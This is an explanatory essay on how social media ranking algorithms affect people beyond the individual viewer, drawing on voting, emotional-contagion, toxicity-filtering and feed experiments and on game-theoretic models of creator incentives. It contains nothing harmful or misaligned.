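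Clicks on the "I Voted" button spread further. Friends of people who got the banner made about 1.4 million extra clicks, and close friends of close friends made another million. Bond and colleagues think it plausible that voting itself spread partly through conversations in person, which a platform that traced only shares and replies would miss.

Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched about 15 million users to voting records. This time Facebook separately assigned the banner and the feed stories saying that particular friends had voted. Receiving both raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend who got the banner added 0.10 points to a person's chance of voting, and people had about five close friends by the stricter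 definition used that year.

Jones and colleagues estimate that the treatments produced about 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends, for a total three times the direct effect. That ratio is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the direct effect alone corresponds to roughly 11,000 to 160,000 votes. Still, in two experiments in different kinds of election, the effect through friends was probably larger than the direct one.

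Unlike the banner, the feed stories had no detectable effect on the close friends of people who saw them. They changed a close friend's probability of voting by an estimated 0.01 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance. The stories lacked the button and the polling-place link, and they competed for attention with other posts about the election. This result is a reason to be cautious about applying the banner's multiplier to ordinary posts. In both experiments, Facebook put a banner above the feed and added stories about friends' voting to the feed, but it did not vary how the feed was ranked.

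### Emotional words

An experiment that did change the selection of posts in the feed found much smaller effects. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, studied 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. Facebook randomly left out some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word for one group, and some that contained a negative word for another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. Two control groups lost similar numbers of posts regardless of emotional content.

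Users who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words.

| Posts left out | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, which would be too small to notice in any one person's writing. Kramer and colleagues argue that even the smallest effect they found would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Users also wrote less when the feed was less emotional, with about 3% fewer words when positive posts were missing.

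The experiment measured the words people used, which may differ from how they felt. It showed how a changed feed affected the same user's posts, but not whether those posts then affected the user's friends. Facebook removed some posts from feeds at random, but it did not test a different ranking formula.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rainfall to study how emotions spread between Facebook friends. Rain changed the emotional content of users' posts and of posts by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. Rain in one city is unlikely to affect people in another except through what their friends tell them. Because the study didn't change anyone's feed, it can't show how a different ranking would alter the spread.

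The study of emotional words also caused a dispute about research ethics. According to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal kept the paper in print, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that although Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on consent, its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

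### Toxic posts

Researchers can also change feeds without a platform's cooperation if users consent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022 to install a browser extension. After two weeks of only recording, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks. A language model estimated the share of human raters who would find each post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3.

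The intervention removed about 7% of the content and lowered the average toxicity of what the treated group saw by 73%. The toxicity of what these users wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, relative to the average. It did not change significantly on YouTube, where people mainly go to watch videos. These effects are far larger than those on emotional words, but the change in what people saw was also far larger, and the estimates come from a much smaller group of heavy desktop users.

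A rough calculation connects this result to the linear model. On Twitter, the average toxicity score of what treated users saw fell by 0.048, and the score of what they wrote fell by 0.019, or 0.4 times as much. If the toxicity people see changes one for one with the toxicity people write, each hop would pass on 0.4 of the previous change, and hiding toxic posts from everyone would have a multiplier of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.019 alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.8. The one-for-one assumption may also make the multiplier too high, since popular accounts write much of what people read and might respond less to what they see.

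The extension hid posts after the platforms had chosen them. The platforms' rankings stayed the same throughout, and the posts they offered the two groups were equally toxic on average. The experiment therefore shows what happens when toxic posts are removed from a feed, but not what a ranking system trained to avoid them would replace them with.

Hiding toxic posts also reduced engagement. Treated users spent 9% less time on Facebook and loaded 27% fewer advertisements there. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments. A ranker that maximizes each viewer's engagement can therefore favor toxic posts without counting the toxic replies they lead to.

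It is less clear whether filtering out toxic posts benefits the viewer. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which 664 users had a similar extension for six weeks, once during the 2024 US election campaign and once outside it. Filtering out toxic posts made their mental health worse. Possible reasons are that they felt lonelier and that they thought less well of their own morals relative to other people's. If both experiments are right, even a platform that ranked posts by their effect on each viewer's mental health could favour toxic ones, because the ranking would leave out the harm that the viewer's own toxic posts do to other people.

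## How ranking decides who creates and what they make

In the examples so far, a user's feed affected others through what that user passed on. A feed can also affect people the user never communicates with, because every post in it gives its creator an audience. Creators are everyone who supplies content to a platform, from people who post holiday photographs to newspapers and political parties. Most of them respond more to the total attention they get than to any one viewer. That attention can bring money, votes or just the pleasure of a reply.

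If *a*ᵢ(*c*) is the attention that creator *c* gets through user *i*'s feed, the creator's total is

*A*(*c*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*c*)

This total influences whether *c* keeps posting and what *c* posts about. *c*'s new posts become candidates for everyone's feed. Local ranking treats the candidates as fixed, so when it picks a post for Ana, it doesn't account for how her attention will change what the post's creator later offers to Ben.

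### When a creator leaves

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the problem with two creators and eight users, five closer in taste to creator 1 and three closer to creator 2. Each user asks for one recommendation per period, and a creator who gets fewer than four users in a period leaves permanently.

Suppose a good match is worth 1.0 to a user and a bad one 0.2. One of creator 1's five users is nearly indifferent between creators 1 and 2 and would get 0.9 from creator 2.

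| Ranking | Total in the first period | Total in each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Each user gets the best match | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| The borderline user gets creator 2 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Local ranking gives everyone a good match at first, but creator 2 has only three users and leaves. Those three are then left with creator 1, and the total per period is 5 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 5.6. If the platform moves the borderline user to creator 2, both creators have four users and stay. She loses 0.1 per period, but three other people each keep the 0.8 per period they would have lost after creator 2 left. Over two periods, the total is 15.8 if the platform moves her and 13.6 if it doesn't.

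A local ranker would not reach this solution even with a longer time horizon. The borderline user prefers creator 1, who stays in either case, so her own feed never gets worse. The three users who prefer creator 2 already see creator 2 for as long as they can, and the only reason to move the borderline user to creator 2 is the effect on those three.

The size of that effect depends on where the other users go. If creator 2 already had four users, sending a fifth would lose 0.1 without sparing any user a loss. If each creator needed five users, eight users could not support both.

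The scenario comes from *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020). The paper's version has six users and three creators, and each creator needs two users. The third creator has only one natural user. Moving a user from the second creator to the third leaves the second with too few, so a user of the first creator has to move to the second. Each of the two moved users loses a small amount per period (2ε), but the third creator's natural user keeps a match worth 2 instead of getting one worth 0.

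A rescue may reduce one user's benefit by far more than it raises the total. In another of the paper's examples, the best policy raises the total by ε and reduces one user's benefit by 8ε. A platform that maximizes a plain sum would accept that trade, but someone who cares about how benefits are distributed might not.

Mladenov and colleagues turn the general problem into a constrained matching problem. The platform maximizes users' total benefit but may recommend a creator only if it sends that creator enough users to keep the creator on the platform. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A fast method can guarantee about 37% (1/*e*) of the best total.

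Keeping every creator is not necessarily good for users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform with a popular creator, a niche creator and a third whose content no group prefers. Ranking by best match gives the popular creator 200 out of every 210 recommendations, the niche creator 10 and the third none, so the niche and third creators are likely to leave. Guaranteeing every creator some minimum exposure keeps the niche creator, but it also shows users content that none of them wants. X's fixed lift for authors with small audiences has the same weakness.

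These models assume the platform knows exactly when a creator will leave. Boutilier and colleagues list other unrealistic assumptions in their example, including fixed tastes, no rival platforms and creators who do not act strategically. Real creators can also change what they make, and may do so long before they leave.

### A game between creators

Economists and computer scientists model this choice as a game between creators. Each creator's strategy is the content they make, and the payoff is usually the number of users who get it in their feeds, minus the cost of making it. A fixed ranking rule determines the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no creator can gain by changing only their own. It is pure if each creator settles on one item and mixed if creators choose at random with particular probabilities.

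*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with two creators and three users. Creator 1 can make one of two items, here called a quiz and a guide. Creator 2 can make only one, here called a recipe. The table gives each user's satisfaction with each item.

| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
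| Quiz (creator 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Guide (creator 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Recipe (creator 2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The platform shows each user the most satisfying item available. If creator 1 makes the guide, only user 3 sees it. The other two get the recipe, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If creator 1 makes the quiz, users 2 and 3 both see it, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. Creator 1 wants viewers, so they make the quiz.

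The ranking of user 2's feed gives user 2 an extra 0.1 but contributes to user 3 getting 0.2 instead of 0.9. User 2 slightly prefers the quiz to the recipe, and this extra viewer makes the quiz worthwhile for creator 1. If the platform always gave user 2 the recipe, creator 1 would have one viewer with either the quiz or the guide, and so no reason to avoid the guide.

Rewarding creators for satisfaction instead of views would not solve the problem here, because creator 1 would earn 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 from the quiz and only 0.9 from the guide. Rewarding them for the satisfaction that an item adds to what others already offer would work. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use the Shapley value, which averages this contribution over every order in which the creators could arrive. For user 3, the guide adds 0.9 if it comes before the recipe and 0.8 if it comes after, so creator 1 would earn 0.85. Over all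 three users, creator 1 would earn 1.60 from the guide and 0.70 from the quiz.

In their system these values are the probabilities of showing each item, and they can add up to less than 1, so users sometimes see nothing. If an empty slot is worth zero, the users' total with the guide is about 2.1, compared with 2.0 under ordinary ranking and 2.6 if creator 1 simply made the guide.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that no ranking rule can meet three requirements together: always showing an item, always having a pure equilibrium, and satisfying four fairness conditions. Under the fairness conditions, the rule must never show users items that have no value to them, must treat equally satisfying items equally, and must favour the most satisfying item. A user's recommendations must also not depend on which other users are present, which is a form of local ranking.

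The proof uses a game like rock, paper, scissors, in which two creators choose from the same three items. With best-match ranking, each item wins two of the three users against one of the other items and loses two of the three against the remaining one. Whoever is behind can always switch to the item that beats the opponent's, so the creators never settle. *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2020) shows that, in a different simplified model, creators who keep adjusting always reach a pure equilibrium, though it can take exponentially long. A real platform may therefore spend most of its time out of equilibrium even where an equilibrium exists.

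### Popular topics and niches

Creators can also crowd into the same topic. Yao, Li and colleagues study a game with *n* creators and 2*n* users in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023). One topic interests *n* + 1 of the users, and the other *n* − 1 each have a topic of their own. Each creator chooses one topic, at no cost.

With four creators there are again eight users. Five share an interest, and the other three each have a different one. Each user looks at one post and gets 1 if it is on the right topic and 0 otherwise. If all four creators choose the popular topic, they share five viewers, an average of 1.25 each. A creator who switched to a niche would get only one viewer, so nobody switches. The users' total is then 5, whereas it would be 8 with one creator on each topic. As the number of creators grows, the equilibrium total falls towards half of the best possible.

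Yao and colleagues prove more generally that when users look at the top *K* posts, the equilibrium total in a large game of this kind is at most *K*/(*K* + 1) of the best possible total, which is 50% for *K* = 1 and 80% for *K* = 4. This limit applies to every reward rule that is merit-based and monotone. A rule is merit-based if irrelevant content gets no reward, better matches get at least as much as worse ones, and no creator gets more because a competitor improved. It is monotone if creators' total reward never falls when one of them makes a better match. Common rules that reward creators by views or engagement satisfy both conditions.

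The loss disappears if a creator earns only the margin over the next-best post. Two creators on the popular topic would then have no margin over each other and earn nothing, so in the eight-user game each creator would take a different topic. This rule breaks monotonicity, because the total reward falls when a second good creator arrives. But it still adds up rewards user by user, so that addition alone does not cause the crowding. The crowding comes from rewarding a creator in full for a view that another creator would have served just as well. Yao and colleagues show that rewards of this type can be chosen so that the outcome with the best total is always an equilibrium, although some games may also have worse equilibria.

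Creators in the game above can't outdo one another on a topic, so entering a crowded one takes no extra effort. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) lets creators choose both a genre and a level of quality. Each item and each user has a list of numbers, as in X's retrieval stage, and each user gets the item whose list best matches their own. A creator's profit is the number of users won minus the cost of the item. If the item's list is drawn as an arrow, its cost is the arrow's length raised to a power β. A larger β makes additional quality more expensive.

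If two equally large groups have unrelated tastes, say for drama and for comedy, an item worth *q* to one group and nothing to the other costs *q*^β to make. An item worth *q* to both groups has length √2 × *q*, so it costs 2^(β/2) × *q*^β. Making two separate items costs 2 × *q*^β. If β is 2, the single item costs the same as the pair, and above 2 it costs more. Creators also begin to specialize when β exceeds 2. Up to β = 2, there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same mixture of drama and comedy, and above it every symmetric equilibrium has several genres. In a symmetric equilibrium, all creators choose what to make with the same probabilities, but they can still end up making different things.

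The threshold rises as the groups' tastes become more alike. If θ is the angle between the two taste lists, it is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 for unrelated tastes (90° apart) and 4 for tastes 60° apart, and there is no finite threshold for identical tastes. It does not depend on the number of creators. Specialization also softens competition, because creators can keep some profit when there are several genres but compete it all away when everyone works in one.

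The same local rule can thus produce variety or sameness, depending on costs and tastes. Jagadeesan and colleagues and Yao and colleagues assume that the platform knows exactly what users like. If it has only an estimate of someone's taste, creators will aim at the estimate. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) proves that one such game has an equilibrium in which all creators match the estimated taste exactly. Creators would then reproduce the platform's errors in what they make, and users could not escape those errors by looking further down the feed.

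### Effort and quality

When users agree on what is good, best-match ranking can serve them well. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study creators who differ only in the quality they choose. The platform decides how often to show the best item, the second best, and so on. They prove that always showing the best item maximizes the quality users see. But if creators' costs rise faster than quality, the average quality of all items on the platform is highest when every item except the worst gets equal exposure.

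Their formula can be worked out for three creators whose cost is the square of the quality they choose.

| Rule | Average quality that users see | Average quality of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the best item | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Show each of the top two half the time | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Spreading exposure encourages creators who would rarely come first, but it also shows users the second-best item half the time. If the platform values a mixture of the two averages, the best rule gives the top item at least as much exposure as any other, the last item none, and those in between equal shares. In this model, showing each user the best item also gives creators the right incentive for users, so users have no reason to object to a ranker that does this.

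That conclusion depends on the platform observing quality immediately, but in practice it has to learn quality from how people react. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that picks a creator before it has any reactions to the creator's new post, so better work is rewarded only through future recommendations. Standard learning methods give each new observation less influence as data accumulate. One good post therefore helps a creator's prospects less over time, while the effort it takes stays the same.

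Hu and colleagues prove that creators' equilibrium effort approaches zero over time under two standard recommendation methods. With quadratic costs and full information about past posts, the upper limit on effort is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundredfold increase in rounds reduces it to a tenth. Methods that punish creators for poor work can keep effort up. The result assumes that creators plan all their posts in advance and value the present more than the future. It may fit established channels better than newcomers, because one successful video can still greatly change a newcomer's prospects.

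### Clickbait

Engagement ranking adds a further problem, since creators can raise engagement in ways that make the reader worse off. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model posts with two ingredients, quality (*q*) and gaming tricks (*g*), such as a sensational headline. In their main example,

- engagement = *q* + *g*
- reader's outcome = *q* − *g*/*t* + α
- creator's cost = *q* + γ*g*

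Here *t* is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is what the reader gets from a post made without effort, and γ, which is below 1, is the effort tricks take relative to quality. Readers ignore any post that would give them less than zero. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement among those the reader would accept.

Take *t* = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, and compare two posts that cost their creators the same.

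| Post | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Reader's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Clickbait | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 2.00 | 0 |

The platform shows the clickbait, and the reader is no better off than without it. Readers would ignore clickbait that had no quality, so in equilibrium creators include just enough quality to make their tricks tolerable. When all readers have the same tolerance, posts with more tricks therefore have at least as much quality as posts with fewer.

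Choosing at random among acceptable posts would be better for these readers. Creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and each reader would get the baseline outcome of 1. Under engagement ranking, creators add quality only to offset tricks, so the outcome never rises above 1 and is usually lower. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that once creators have adapted, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. A platform that cares only about engagement may therefore have reason to rank by something else.

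Making tricks harder can lower quality. In the example, a creator gains 1 from being shown and so won't put in more than 1 unit of effort. When γ is 0.1, the highest quality a creator can reach within that limit, in a post that readers barely accept, is about 0.82. When γ is 0.5, it is 0.33, because tricks take up more of the effort. Publishing the ranking weights, as X did in August 2026, presumably makes tricks easier. In this model, that could raise both quality and the use of tricks, and readers might gain nothing from the extra quality.

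A reader in such a market could not get better posts by changing how their own feed is ranked. Switching to a chronological feed, for example, would only show them the same posts in a different order. Creators write for the total audience, so most posts will contain tricks as long as most feeds reward them.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about posts in their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry a post's author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.13 in the engagement-based feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political posts in chronological feeds, it was close to zero. Even the positive correlations are weak support for the model, because likes are a form of engagement. If people like angry posts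 more, anger and likes will rise together whatever the quality of the posts.

### Experiments on how much people post

Two platforms have tested whether a change in other people's feeds affects how much creators post. LinkedIn's system, which *Feedback Shaping* describes, scores a post for a reader as

α × (expected value to the reader) + (1 − α) × P(feedback) × *C*

P(feedback) is the probability that the reader reacts to the post, for instance with a like or comment, and α sets the balance between reader and creator. *C* is how much more likely the creator is to post again after getting a little more feedback. LinkedIn's data from about 100 million users suggested that the first few reactions matter most and that people who rarely post are especially sensitive to them.

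In the simplest version, *C* is *e*^(−*E*), where *E* is the amount of feedback the creator can expect anyway. *C* is 1 for a creator who expects none and about 0.05 for one who expects three reactions. Suppose α is 0.8 and a reader would react to either of two posts with probability 0.2. A post worth 0.50 to the reader, by an author who expects three reactions, scores 0.402. A post worth 0.48, by an author who expects none, scores 0.424 and ranks first. The reader loses 0.02, but the second author may be encouraged to write again.

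To measure the effect on creators, LinkedIn chose a sample of members and changed their connections' feeds but not their own. Compared with a feed that ignored creators, the simple rule increased the number of creators who stayed active from one week to the next by 5.26% (*p* = 0.02). LinkedIn then replaced the rule with a model that estimated each creator's sensitivity. The number rose by a further 3.5%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). However, there was a significant increase in the number of people who got a response after posting or commenting publicly.

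Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, ran a larger intervention on its short-video app Kwai, which has over 100 million users and 10 million creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for 200 people for each new video whose reactions would please its creator, whereas an ordinary recommender looks for videos for each user. It gives more weight to likes and comments than an ordinary ranker does, and less to viewing time, because creators can't see how long each person watched. Only 2% of all recommendations come from this system.

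Kwai divided both its users and its creators into separate groups, so that treated users saw only videos by treated creators. This design has its own biases. During a 21-day test, the number of people posting each day rose gradually, and by the end it was 2.9% higher than in the control group. The control group's system already favoured new videos with few views, so the effect compared with giving them no such help may be larger. Chen and colleagues state that measures of user satisfaction, including viewing time, did not fall.

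New videos in the treated group also became more likely to reach 1,000 or 10,000 views, far more than the 200 viewers the system had picked for each. The ordinary ranker had evidently learned from the first reactions and recommended the videos to others. A few early viewers can therefore influence both the creator and a much wider audience.

In both cases, random assignment gives good evidence that creators post more when the platform sends them more responsive audiences. But LinkedIn and Kwai counted creators and their activity, and did not measure whether the additional posts were good for their readers. LinkedIn's formula would encourage someone who posts insults as much as someone who posts useful advice if both responded equally to feedback. The tests also provide little evidence about whether creators changed their subject or tone, which most of the game models are about.

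### Facebook's score of 2018

The best-known evidence on how ranking affects what creators make comes from Facebook. In January 2018, the company announced that its feed would promote interactions with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reports that Facebook measured success by a score called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

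| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or confirmed attendance at an event | 30 |

In Facebook's formula, a significant comment, friendly or hostile, was worth as much as 30 likes before multipliers adjusted the points for how close the people were. The formula also boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on.

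That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Posts about self-care and animals did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

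Political parties told Facebook similar things. In an internal report from April 2019, two of the company's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard comparable complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

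These accounts fit the models well, since creators noticed what the score rewarded and made more of it. The parties and publishers knew firsthand what they had changed, but their explanations of why they changed it are less reliable. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had a commercial reason to complain, and a party that has become more negative has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and the documents do not name the party.

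Other things were changing at the same time. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence. The clashes could account for much of that rise without any change in ranking. Facebook's reform also deliberately cut the reach of many publishers, and a publisher that is losing readers may turn to sensational stories to win them back, however much weight the ranking gives comments. Unlike LinkedIn and Kwai, Facebook did not keep a randomly chosen group of creators under the old rules for comparison.

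In its reply to the article, Facebook did not dispute that some creators had adapted. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. He may well be right about the long trend, but the score could still have made parties' posts more negative than they would otherwise have been. Facebook later reduced the influence of predicted comments and shares on political posts because, Backstrom said, the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects such as politics had come to outweigh the benefits.

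## Effects on the discussion that all users share

Facebook's ranking can affect people who have never used Facebook. If political parties become more hostile because attacks do well on the platform, the attacks will also turn up in speeches, on television and in conversations at work. Even if nobody forwards a post, the attacks reach everyone who hears this public discussion, including users who follow none of the parties.

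### What users have in common

People share an agenda, the set of topics they treat as worth discussing. Public attention is limited, so in a week when everyone argues about a celebrity's insult, fewer people discuss the closure of a hospital. Even if Ben cares most about the hospital, he can't hold a public debate about it alone.

People also form an impression of what others believe. Suppose Ana supports a new cycle lane, reads twenty furious posts against it and concludes that most of her neighbours oppose it. If other supporters conclude the same and keep quiet, the council will hear mainly from opponents, even if they are a minority. Milli and colleagues discuss a theory that ranking algorithms cause such misperceptions by favouring the moral and emotional content that people are quickest to notice.

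Users also share a tone. Newcomers learn from existing posts how rude they can be to strangers, and someone with polite friends still has to put up with the general level of rudeness when commenting on a news story.

Finally, a debate needs some agreed facts. Two people can hardly discuss vaccination policy if they disagree about whether vaccines work. Asterisk's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* describes a widespread sense that Americans are losing the ability to agree on basic facts. It cites surveys in which 20% of Americans thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. The essay is sceptical that algorithms are to blame.

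### A model with a million users

Let *D* stand for the state of the shared discussion. It could be a list of numbers, such as the share of attention each topic gets, the average hostility of posts and the proportion of people who know a certain fact. *D* depends on all the feeds and enters every user's outcome:

*D* = *F*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

*W* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *D*)

This is a special case of the earlier total *W*, in which other people's feeds matter to a user only through *D*. If the platform changes user *i*'s feed, then

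Δ*W* = (effect of the new feed on *i*, with *D* unchanged) + Σⱼ (effect of the change in *D* on *j*)

where *j* runs over all users, including *i*. On a large platform, one feed hardly changes *D*, so each term in the sum is tiny. But the sum has as many terms as the platform has users, so it can still outweigh the direct effect.

On a platform with 1,000,000 users, a post such as a sneering joke about a politician might give each viewer a gain worth 1 cent. Each view might also make the discussion slightly worse, which costs every user 0.0001 cents. One view would then produce a gain of 1 cent and a total cost of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 cents. The viewer bears only 0.0001 cents of this, so a ranker that perfectly measured what is good for the viewer would still favour the joke.

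If the platform shows one of these posts to everybody, each user gains 1 cent from the joke but loses 100 cents from the million exposures, for a net loss of 99 cents.

Suppose the platform first tests the change on 10,000 users. Their exposures cost each of the million users 1 cent, whether treated or control. Treated users also gain 1 cent, so they break even and end up 1 cent ahead of control users, and the result supports the launch. The table gives each user's outcome in cents for tests of different sizes.

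| Users shown the post | Treated user | Control user | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 500,000 | −49 | −50 | +1 |
| 1,000,000 | −99 | none left | none |

A larger test gives the same result, because both groups always share the same *D*. The platform might notice that everyone was worse off than a month earlier, but a scandal or a holiday could also explain that.

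The test can also miss a benefit. A clear report on how the council spends its money might bore each viewer, at a cost of 1 cent, but improve the discussion by 0.0001 cents for every user each time someone views it. The test would show a loss of 1 cent, although a full launch would leave each user 99 cents better off.

The figure of 0.0001 cents is invented. If the joke cost each user less than a millionth of a cent, it would do more good than harm. Nobody could detect a cost of either size in a single person. The example also assumes that every exposure does the same damage, but the thousandth joke about a politician may add little, and a topic may have to appear in many feeds before it gets onto the agenda.

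### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on feeds and political attitudes took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics and Meta researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on both platforms with reverse-chronological ones, which show the newest posts first.

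After the change, people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But there was no significant change in their political knowledge, their political attitudes, or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

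*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from those who agree with them. The experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, compared the normal feed with one that ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. These posts made up 53.7% of what users saw with the normal feed and 36.2% with the altered one. The study found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

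A third experiment removed most reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. Cunningham (2023), an economist who compared the three experiments, puts the loss of news knowledge at 0.07 standard deviations. For the effect on affective polarization, he gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.03 standard deviations in each experiment.

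All three experiments measured changes in individual viewers. Both groups lived through the same campaign and heard the same speeches, and most of the people whose posts they read still had ordinary feeds. The result on news knowledge is also about what individuals knew. If Facebook had removed reshares for everyone, the friends each user could ask about the news would also have known less.

It is also unclear how typical the control groups' feeds were. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one.

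### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments mostly took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some and off for others.

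The table shows the effect of each switch compared with staying put, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

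The first four effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, since about three times as many participants had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues found part of the explanation in the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and people who had just switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it, so they keep seeing much of the content that influenced them.

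The two groups of users might differ in other ways. People had chosen their original setting themselves, and those who went to the trouble of selecting a chronological feed might react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

This experiment, too, measured changes in the viewer and in the viewer's own feed. It compared people with different feeds in a country where X's algorithm was already selecting posts for most participants and, presumably, most other users. Any effect the algorithm had on the national debate would have reached both groups.

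### Divisive and hostile posts

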